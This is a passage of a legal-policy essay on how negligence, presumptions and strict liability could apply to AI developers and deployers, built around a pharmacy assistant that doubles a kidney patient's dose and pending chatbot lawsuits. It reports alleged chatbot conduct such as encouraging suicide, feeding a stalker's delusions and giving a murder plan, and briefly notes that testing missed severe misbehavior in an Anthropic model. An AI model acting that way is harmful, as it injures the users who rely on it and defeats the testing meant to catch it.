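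The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) sets out three tiers of proposed duties for AI developers. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies in the third tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, would have to let a licensed outside organization continuously assess their safety work. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. A pharmacy chain that rents its model would owe none of these duties.

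The outside assessor would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This resembles the Hand formula but is more lenient. If applied to the pharmacy's assistant, it would allow deployment without any testing, because the assistant is worth $8 million a year and would cause $2 million in injuries. Under the Hand formula, the chain would still be negligent for not spending $300,000 on tests that would save $1 million. A developer could therefore meet the bill's benchmark for catastrophic risk and still have carelessly omitted a cheap precaution.

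The bill's preemption clause is fairly narrow. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate deployers and enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not single out AI developers. Those include negligence law, so the patient could still sue both companies. The explicit exception is valuable because the Supreme Court, in its *Riegel* decision on medical devices, treated ordinary tort duties as state "requirements" that Congress had displaced.

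Earlier proposals went further. In June 2026 the same sponsors circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to ArcaMax. They narrowed the draft after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, the moratorium would have shielded AI companies from accountability under state law, despite a clause that appeared to preserve civil liability. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

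Senators have also discussed a federal "duty of care" for the most advanced models, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, September 2026). Companies would have to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe. The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the preemption clause covered private suits, victims could lose a claim they have now.

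The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for failings such as careless design and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable in narrower circumstances, for example if they had substantially modified the system. Congress has not passed the bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes another draft, from October 2026, meant to make it easier to sue developers.

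Other proposals concern children. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) points out that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to minors. The group wants Congress to give developers and deployers a general duty to take precautions against foreseeable harm, and to make them demonstrate reasonable care through evaluations with published results. Unlike the frontier laws, this would cover ordinary injuries, but only to minors.

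| Law | Whom it covers | Effect on an adult patient's negligence suit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | No direct effect |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | No direct effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Firms using automated decisions about people | Probably none |
| Texas act (in force) | Developers and deployers | None, since its protection covers only the state's cases |
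| AB 316 (in force) | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes the autonomy defense |
| EU AI Act (partly in force) | Providers and deployers | Depends on national law |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Frontier developers | Would preserve the claim |

### Naming the tests or requiring care

A law can specify which tests firms must run, or it can require reasonable care and leave the details to courts. Judges once tried the first approach for drivers at railroad crossings. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who could not otherwise be sure that no train was near had to stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Cardozo, who had since joined the Court, explained why this was a poor rule. By the time a driver had looked down the track, walked back and started his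 truck, a train could have arrived. The Court went back to letting juries decide whether a driver had been careful enough.

A statute requiring 1,000 kidney questions has the same strengths and weaknesses as Holmes's rule. The chain knows exactly what to do and can budget $40,000 for it, at $40 an answer. A court can check compliance in minutes. But if the statute printed the questions, they would soon end up in developers' training data, and a perfect score would prove little. One thousand questions would also be too few for a chain whose average injury cost $4 million, since that chain needed 15,000 to meet its pass mark.

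Thresholds based on computing power can become outdated in the same way. If developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, dangerous models will fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act's summary describes a power to raise that threshold by regulation, which would exempt more developers, but no power to lower it.

An open standard adapts to such changes but gives firms less notice. AI Frontiers warns that developers would have to guess what phrases like "unreasonable risk" mean, and that this is harder for small firms without compliance teams. Businesses raised a similar complaint in Colorado, where the attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" of the new law. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making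 Technology Act* that the promise was not binding and left those words undefined. The Chamber represents the businesses the rules would bind, but it is right that a firm cannot base its plans on a promise with undefined terms.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that detailed rules take more work to write, while open standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing when the same situation comes up often. His argument suggests that a statute could require the steps nearly every deployer should take, which are recording the model version tested, setting a pass mark beforehand and keeping the results. Those requirements would not become outdated quickly. The number and content of test questions depend on the use, so an agency or standards body that can revise them is better placed to set them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly have a Commerce Department official set minimum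 requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year.

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own rules, so the rules are clear to the company and easy to update. However, a developer that writes weak rules can follow them more easily.

### Whether compliance should protect a firm

One argument for a safe harbor is that jury trials are unpredictable. A chain could test and monitor its assistant well and still lose in court because the jury sympathized with one badly injured patient. If that risk keeps useful assistants off the market, patients miss out on their benefits. A clear safe harbor would also give small chains a target they can afford to meet, and give firms a reason to adopt good standards before a court forces them to.

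According to AI Frontiers, an early version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they complied with third-party standards, even ones that no legislature had enacted. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. Xinhua's account of the two laws mentions criteria for designating independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, due by 2029, but no liability shield for developers.

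The main objection to a safe harbor is that it removes the legal reason to do more than the standard requires. If a safe harbor required pharmacies to test their assistants but not to monitor them, a protected chain could save the $400,000 a year that monitoring costs and leave its patients to bear $500,000 in injuries. If the average injury cost $4 million, those patients would lose $10 million a year. The quality of the standard therefore matters far more under a safe harbor than in an ordinary trial, where a plaintiff can point out what the standard omits.

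AI standards are not yet good enough for that. AI Frontiers notes the shortage of qualified auditors and warns of "accountability theatre", in which firms produce paperwork without making anything safer. The FRONTIER Act would also limit the auditors' own liability. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This might persuade more organizations to enter a risky business. But victims could not sue an assessor that was merely careless, and the main check on its work would be the possible loss of its license.

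A rebuttable presumption gives firms some of the same certainty and is less harsh on the people they injure. The chain that asked its 1,000 questions would begin the trial with an advantage. A patient with no evidence beyond her injury would probably lose, but she could still win if her lawyer found the twelve dangerous answers in the chain's files.

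## Proving carelessness when the failure cannot be explained

The pharmacy patient has sued, and nobody at either company can say why the assistant doubled her dose. Her lawyer does not have to explain what happened inside the model. The lawyer has to prove that the assistant's answer injured her, that the chain or the developer was careless, and that the care it failed to take would probably have prevented the injury. Each point needs its own evidence, so a patient who can easily prove carelessness may still lose because she cannot show that care would have made a difference.

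In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive. Even if the transcript confirms that it designed the schedule, they will need medical evidence that the tapering killed her. To win in negligence, they will also have to name something OpenAI should have done and show that it would probably have prevented ChatGPT from giving this answer.

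### Whether the model caused the injury

This is the easy part for the pharmacy patient. The chain's log contains her question and the answer, and her doctors can testify that the overdose put her in hospital. It is much harder in the suits over suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

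That history does not defeat the claim by itself. California's "substantial factor" test allows for other causes, so jurors could decide that the chatbot made an existing danger worse. The hundred referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards were working, but the family can answer that a system which detected a boy in danger a hundred times should have done more than repeat the referral. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that negligence claims in such cases will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

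Sometimes a victim cannot even show which model was involved. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack by someone who downloaded a model and ran it privately. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log what users do with it, but there may be no record of what a downloaded copy did.

### What the records show about care

Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge a developer without understanding the model's internals, just as they can judge a careless driver without neuroscience. When someone sues over the design of a car, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions about release and the fatality rate of the whole product line. The pharmacy chain has equivalent records. A report of six dangerous answers in 400, together with a manager's email that reads "launch Monday anyway", could prove carelessness even though nobody knows why the six answers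 were wrong.

The Raine family's case against OpenAI depends on records of this kind. The family alleges that the company moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a later suit, makes much the same accusation. OpenAI replied in the Raine case that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and no court has decided who is right.

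The original test plan, the list of tests OpenAI ran and the messages about the launch date would settle most of this dispute. If OpenAI ran every planned test in a week by assigning more people, the haste is weak evidence of carelessness. But if it dropped a planned test of long conversations with distressed teenagers, the family can point to a specific omission that bears directly on their son's case.

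Logs can prove carelessness after release as well. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of an ex-boyfriend who was stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company called her abuse notice "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. She also alleges that OpenAI's own system had flagged him. If the company's records confirm these claims, she can show what it knew without an expert on neural networks.

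*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts draw more evidence from the AI system itself. Courts would treat its goal-directed behavior as a proxy for human intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The safety architecture is the most useful of these in a negligence case, because people chose the filters and approval steps, and a court can ask why they left one out. The proxy for foresight is weaker, because a model may be able to predict a danger that nobody at the company asked it about. At most, this shows that the company could easily have learned of the danger by asking.

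### Whether the missing care would have spared her

Under the Hand formula, the chain was negligent if it skipped the $300,000 of testing and repair that would have halved its ten injuries a year. But five of the ten victims would have been injured anyway, and nobody can tell which five. Each victim can show only a 50% chance that the testing and repair would have prevented the injury, and must show more than 50% to win. If courts apply this rule strictly, all ten victims lose, and the chain saves $300,000 by skipping the work.

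If the chain had also skipped monitoring, all ten victims would win. Testing and monitoring together would have cut the injuries from ten to two and a half, so each victim would have had a 75% chance of being spared. The chain would pay for every injury, including the two or three that care would not have prevented.

These are averages, and a patient can often make a stronger case with evidence about her own kind of question. Suppose the assistant gave dangerous answers to at least one kidney question in 250. The 750-question test described earlier would have had at least a 95% chance of exposing the problem, and a reasonable chain would then have sent kidney patients to a pharmacist. If the chain skipped that test, the patient has little trouble proving causation.

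Rare flaws are a different matter. Suppose her error came from a flaw that produces a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. If the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones, a test of n conversations would have found the flaw with probability

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

Repairs can fail even after the problem is found, so the last column of the table assumes that 70% of findings lead to an effective repair.

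| Conversations in the omitted test | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of preventing the injury |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 39% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 44% |
| 130,000 | 73% | 51% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 67% |

A patient whose lawyer argues that the chain should have tested 100,000 conversations would therefore fail to prove causation, even though the test would more likely than not have found the flaw. She could strengthen her case by arguing that a reasonable chain does not have to wait for a repair. If it would have stopped answering that type of question as soon as it saw the error, the relevant figure is the 63% chance that the test would have found the flaw, and she wins on causation.

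The patient would probably still lose on breach. At a million conversations a year, the flaw produces ten dangerous answers, and if one in a hundred injures somebody, it causes $20,000 of harm a year. Having pharmacists grade 100,000 answers at $40 each would cost $4 million, and no reasonable firm would spend that to find this flaw. But if software can grade answers reliably for a cent each, a test of 130,000 conversations would cost $1,300 and prevent about $10,000 of harm a year. Omitting the test would then be careless, and the patient could narrowly prove that the omission mattered.

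A court can avoid much of this guesswork if the companies have kept the version of the model that the patient used, along with the chain's instructions. The patient's expert can then run the test that the chain omitted and see whether the error appears. Nobody could do this for the *Anna C*, because its sinking could not be repeated. The expert should choose questions as a sensible tester would have before the accident, since anyone who already knows the patient's question can find the error immediately. The expert should also repeat the test, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If a company destroys the old version after it should have expected a lawsuit, a judge may let jurors assume that the test results would have hurt its case.

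### How courts ease the proof of causation

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that strict liability should replace negligence partly because it is hard to prove that a lack of care caused an injury. As Ramakrishnan presents the argument, a plaintiff may prove that a developer tested too little but be unable to show that more testing would have changed the outcome, because nobody can trace the failure through the model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have faced this problem before and often require less proof of causation when a plaintiff has good evidence of carelessness.

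In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a hormone drug. She developed a rare lung disease and died. The government admitted the mistake but disputed whether the overdose had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote for the Second Circuit that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. The pharmacy patient could use this reasoning, since skipping a dosing test is careless because it makes wrong doses more likely.

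In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required when there was no lifeguard. Nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A chain that carelessly keeps no logs creates the same difficulty, because the logs would have provided evidence of what happened.

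Courts also help plaintiffs who complain of a missing warning. Under the *heeding presumption*, they assume that a person would have followed an adequate warning. The pharmacy patient's best argument may be that the chain should have told kidney patients to confirm the dose with a pharmacist. She would not have to work out whether a test would have found anything, and the chain would have to offer evidence that she would have ignored the advice.

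Courts could also compensate people for a *lost chance*. Many states allow this when a doctor's carelessness reduces a patient's odds of recovery, and they award a share of the damages that matches the reduction. In the example of the chain that skipped testing and caused ten injuries of $200,000 each, the chain pays nothing under the strict rule, and $2 million if jurors use the reasoning in *Zuchowicz* to find for every victim. If each victim instead recovers half of her loss for a 50% chance, the chain pays $1 million, which is exactly the harm that its carelessness added. Courts have mostly confined this approach to medical malpractice. A pharmacy's dosing advice is close enough to medicine that a patient could reasonably ask a court to extend the approach, but a company that builds general chatbots could argue that it doesn't treat patients.

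### When the accident is itself evidence

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man walking past. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court let his claim proceed anyway, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

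One traditional version depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks that control is a poor indicator of whether an AI developer was careless, and prefers the version that depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because firms like the defendant were negligent. To make that version more precise, he proposes a *malfunction doctrine* for negligence, modeled on one that many states already use in product liability. Under it, a plaintiff who proves that a model clearly malfunctioned could reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness.

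He offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under one, the model acts much as a person might, in a way that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as theft or fraud. Under the other, it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or other people. His main examples, which meet both definitions, are a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's false belief that his relatives want to murder him.

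The kidney patient fits only the expectation-based definition. A human pharmacist who gives the wrong dose by mistake is careless at worst, and has not committed a crime or an intentional wrong. But a customer who has just mentioned her kidney disease expects a pharmacy's assistant to take it into account. The chain would reply that it warned her, in a notice on the page, that the assistant can make mistakes. Such a general notice should carry little weight if the chain also advertised the assistant as a source of dosing advice.

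A court could let a malfunction support a *permissive inference* of carelessness, or let it reverse the burden of proof. The two differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose the chain has lost its test records, and the jurors think it equally likely that the chain tested the model well or badly. Under a permissive inference, they may find the chain careless but do not have to. If the burden is reversed, they must find for the patient, because the chain has failed to show that it was probably careful. Ramakrishnan discusses both, but his proposal needs only the permissive inference.

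Ramakrishnan also wants to help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Former employees of those companies founded and staff many of the independent groups that test models, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that many still own shares in their old employers. The groups also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, and university researchers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. The shortage is less serious in a case about dosing advice, where a pharmacist can judge the model's answers and any competent tester can ask the questions.

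Critics could object that if plaintiffs can reach a jury more easily, they have less reason to search a company's files, which is how the public often learns about dangerous products. Ramakrishnan acknowledges this drawback, but he considers it unfair to make a victim who probably has a good case pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people. He adds that plaintiffs in the first chatbot suits have alleged specific misconduct anyway, as one would expect, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring larger damages.

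The doctrine does not settle which company was at fault. The double dose might have come from the developer's model, the chain's instructions or the way the two interacted. A similar problem arose in the California case *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say which of the doctors and nurses was responsible, because he had been unconscious. The court let him use res ipsa loquitur against all of them, so that those who knew what had happened would have to explain. The patient in the double-dose case can argue that the doctrine should apply to both companies because they hold all the records.

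### A rare failure after excellent testing

Falling barrels are good evidence of carelessness because careful warehouses almost never drop them. Careful pharmacy chains do sometimes give wrong doses.

Suppose ten chains like the patient's operate, and half of them neither test nor monitor. Each of these careless chains injures ten people a year, and each careful chain injures about 2.5 on average. The careless chains then injure 50 people a year and the careful ones about 12.5, so about 80% of victims were hurt by a careless chain, and a jury could soundly infer carelessness from the injury alone. If only one chain in ten is careless, it injures ten people while the nine careful chains injure about 22.5. Only about 31% of victims were then hurt by a careless chain, and the same inference would usually be wrong. At these injury rates, the inference is right more often than not only if more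 than a fifth of chains are careless.

Limiting the doctrine to shocking behavior could make a failure much stronger evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful testing makes a chatbot a hundred times less likely to encourage suicide, and one developer in ten is careless. If all developers have the same number of users, about 92% of such failures would come from careless developers. Ramakrishnan calls an egregious malfunction a powerful indication of negligence, which is correct if care reduces such failures by roughly that much. He doesn't give a figure for the reduction, and extensive testing can miss severe misbehavior, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 did.

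A chain that tested its model carefully should be able to defeat the inference by showing the jury its test questions, its pass mark and what it did about each dangerous answer. It should also win under a reversed burden, since those records would make it more likely than not that the chain was careful. But it may have to face a trial first, and a permissive inference leaves jurors free to side with a badly injured patient. Judges could reduce this risk by telling jurors that even a carefully tested model sometimes fails, and that they should weigh the test records before inferring anything from the failure.

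Weil argues that negligence law cannot impose liability for a failure that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a jury could find it careless to release a model at all if the remaining risk was too large. In the lawsuits he examined, every developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. If a developer's model might help someone attack a power grid, arguing that its behavior was unpredictable would practically concede that releasing it was reckless. The pharmacy's remaining risk is small and its service is valuable, so the patient injured by a one-in-100,000 flaw should lose her negligence case.

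### Presuming fault, presuming a defect

Htin's proposal would help the patient more. It would presume the developer negligent whenever an AI system caused harm that could not be explained. The developer could rebut that presumption by proving that it had followed a standardized risk management process. If it relied on NIST's framework, for instance, it would have to produce documents showing that it had completed every step of two of the framework's main functions, "GOVERN" and "MEASURE".

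This makes the presumption too easy to trigger and too easy to rebut. Almost every error by a large model is unexplainable, including errors that remain after excellent testing, so the lack of an explanation is no sign of carelessness. A developer with complete paperwork could rebut the presumption even if it had never tested the model on a kidney question. Htin's proposal also puts the burden on the developer even when the chain's instructions may have caused the error. Ramakrishnan's doctrine has a better trigger because it depends on what the model did. The doctrine also lets the jury consider whether the company's tests were any good.

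Htin cites the European Union's Product Liability Directive as an example of the same shift, but the directive's presumptions concern defects and causation, not carelessness. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Once a victim shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. This is a substantial change in many European countries, although American plaintiffs can already demand documents during a lawsuit.

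A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that the victim suffered.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The malfunction rule closely resembles Ramakrishnan's doctrine, except that it leads to a finding of defect instead of carelessness. If the victim establishes a defect, and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

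Another presumption deals directly with models that nobody can inspect. It applies when the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or causation, particularly because of technical complexity. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a link that a victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The victim must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, a condition Htin omits in saying that the court must presume the link. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

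A European kidney patient could therefore show the court her transcript and medical records, and argue that a pharmacy assistant has obviously malfunctioned if it ignores a kidney disease she told it about. The company could not defeat her claim by proving that it had followed a careful process. It could try a separate defense, which some member states exclude, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available. That defense suits a rare flaw poorly because it depends on whether the flaw could have been found, not on whether finding it was worth the money, and testers know how to find an error that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

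### What courts have decided so far

The best-known American ruling is still *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On May 21, 2025, the federal judge let the case continue and rejected, "at least for now", the company's argument that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write (The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments*, 2025). The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant assuming that the plaintiff's allegations were true and deciding whether they would amount to a valid claim. The judge therefore never examined how the company had tested its chatbot, and the parties settled before a jury could.

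The suits against OpenAI have also produced mainly procedural decisions. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve of them, including the Raine family's. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the judge put the cases on hold until a trial judge could be assigned. Grouping the cases avoids repeating the same disputes about documents and experts, but it does not mean the claims are strong.

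The group also includes *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions before he killed his 83-year-old mother. Soelberg then killed himself, and his estate sued in federal court in *Lyons v. OpenAI*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case concerns the mother's death and the federal case concerns his suicide. In April 2026 the federal judge ruled that the state case was not a reason to pause or dismiss *Lyons*, because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve everything. He did not decide whether OpenAI had been careless.

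In *Doe*, the stalking case, the plaintiff won an order requiring OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The San Francisco judge issued the order at an emergency hearing to prevent immediate harm, not to decide whether OpenAI had been negligent earlier.

Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a July 2026 suit in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs against technology companies, announced three more suits that October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a November suit in which the plaintiff alleges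 that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a plan for murdering her husband. The claims in all these suits remain allegations, as do those in the Florida State University suit.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's developer tested it adequately. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube is the closest precedent, since that litigation also involved an alleged failure to test. But it concerned features that engineers designed deliberately, such as those meant to keep users scrolling, so the jury did not have to decide how much testing is enough for a model whose behavior nobody can predict from its design.

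## Whether a testing standard encourages firms to find risks

Companies will choose their tests with courts in mind if courts judge them by those tests. The pharmacy chain's lawyers know that the injured patient's best evidence would be a test report, dated before she asked her question, showing that the model gave dangerous answers, and that the chain can avoid creating such a report by not running the test.

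### The advantage of not knowing

A test that finds a danger shows that the assistant can cause this kind of injury and that the chain knew it. If the chain then does nothing, jurors may add *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. A chain that finds the kidney error before launch can avoid all this by fixing it, but a fix after launch doesn't undo earlier injuries. If a test in May reveals an error that has been there since January, the report will help everyone the assistant hurt in between sue the chain.

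A firm may save money by not testing for a risk, even when testing would benefit society as a whole. In the pharmacy example, kidney conversations cause $250,000 of injuries a year. Testing them costs $30,000, and sending them to pharmacists gives up $160,000 worth of service, for a total of $190,000 in the first year. This is less than the cost of the injuries, so society gains. But if the chain bears the whole $190,000, it gains only if it would otherwise have paid more than 76% of its victims' losses (190,000 ÷ 250,000). Many victims never sue, and some never learn why they fell ill. If a third of the losses go uncompensated, the chain saves money by not testing the kidney conversations.

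The law addresses this problem through constructive knowledge, under which a chain that should have looked for a danger cannot plead ignorance of it. This works well for the kidney error, since any pharmacist can testify that a proper search would have included kidney questions. But the doctrine handles dangers badly when nobody yet knows how to test for them, as with the behavior that Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise exposed only after the incidents of 2026.

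A company that invents a new test pays for it, may create evidence against itself, and gives competitors the method if it publishes. In *The limits of liability*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) describes safety research as a public good, which markets tend to undersupply because others can use the results without paying. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability, but he does not think liability alone can solve this problem, so he suggests prizes and subsidies.

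Ramakrishnan concludes that tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. The prospect of bad publicity already gives them a reason not to look, and the prospect of lawsuits adds another. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentives, but regulators can demand tests, reports or recalls from them. Frontier AI developers face much weaker rules, and they employ most of the people who could discover how a model might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate such risks before they cause harm, and to let officials or independent experts check the work. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He changed his mind because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

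Ramakrishnan also considers changes to liability itself. A legislature could impose extra damages on a developer that had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm it caused, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, it could make the company's directors pay personally. If courts doubled the damages against a pharmacy chain that never looked for risks, the share of losses that victims must recover before looking saves the chain money would fall from 76% to 38%. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and they would not address injuries that nobody traces to the model.

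His argument rests on incentives and on the history of lawsuits over toxic substances, not on data about AI developers. Some of the evidence he cites shows that lawsuits can reveal risks, including a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that plaintiffs' lawyers had a direct investigative role in starting car recalls. Both effects are possible, because a lawsuit may expose a danger after people are hurt while the fear of lawsuits keeps a company from looking earlier. The policy writer Dean Ball is more skeptical about liability in general. In an exchange with readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he refers, without giving figures, to a wide empirical literature that casts doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions at all. A critic named Cullen replies, also without figures, that price signals such as liability are imperfect but still among the better tools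 available.

### Tests that look good in court

A company may also run plenty of tests and choose the ones it expects to pass. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one kidney question in a hundred, and one conversation in fifty concerns kidneys. For $30,000, the chain can grade 750 answers. If it asks 750 kidney questions, it is almost certain to find the error. If it asks 750 ordinary questions, only one in 5,000 will expose the error, so the chance of a clean record is

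(1 − 1/5,000)⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 86%

Either way, the chain can tell a jury that it asked 750 questions. The less useful test will probably produce the better exhibit.

Companies already cite passed tests in their defense. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI pointed to a published safety scorecard as proof that GPT-4o had passed. Jurors cannot tell from a scorecard whether the tests were a serious attempt to find risks, though citing one does not suggest that they weren't. To judge that, jurors need to hear why the company chose those questions, what it expected to find, and whether its testers could catch deliberately planted errors.

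The same incentive can lead to good testing. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's lawyer can tell its managers that careful testing offers some protection from liability, whereas under strict liability the lawyer can say only that testing may prevent some injuries.

### Making firms pay however careful they were

Developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost, and *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability to make them bear it. The kidney patient would have to prove only that the assistant injured her, and the court would not have to judge how well the chain had tested it.

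Strict liability would not use testing as the measure of care, but the chain would still have a reason to test, because it would have to pay for the two or three injuries a year that remain after testing and monitoring. If one of its engineers thought of a new $50,000 check that prevented one $200,000 injury a year, the chain would save $150,000 by using it. Under negligence, the chain would not have this incentive to look for faults that courts don't expect it to find, since a court is unlikely to blame a firm for failing to invent a precaution. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability for AI, where nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

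The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has drafted a model state law that would declare the development and release of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous, a legal category that includes blasting, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In its summary of the bill, the group argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when a company makes its safety choices in private. This overstates the difficulty, because plaintiffs can demand a company's documents, although these will not include results from tests that were never run.

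Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of strict liability would cover too much. Suppose a student learns enough programming from a model to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, or a university carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases and it misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks almost no court would make the model's developer pay in these cases, and a developer could hardly foresee or insure against every way other people might use a general-purpose model.

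If strict liability applied only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, courts would have to decide which capabilities qualify. Ramakrishnan asks where a court would draw the line between attacking a power grid, finding flaws in complicated software and finding flaws in simple software. He thinks the only sensible way is to compare each capability's risks with its benefits, which negligence law already does. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly avoids this difficulty by tying liability to catastrophic harm instead of to a particular capability.

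His other objection concerns benefits that a company does not collect. Suppose the assistant is free, and a certain kind of answer is worth $1 to the chain and $7 to its customers. If one such answer in a thousand is dangerous, at an average cost of $2,000, the expected harm is $2 per answer. Each answer then produces a net benefit of $6, but under strict liability the chain loses $1 on it, so it will tell the assistant to refuse the question. Under negligence, the chain can reasonably let the assistant answer, provided it has taken every cheap precaution.

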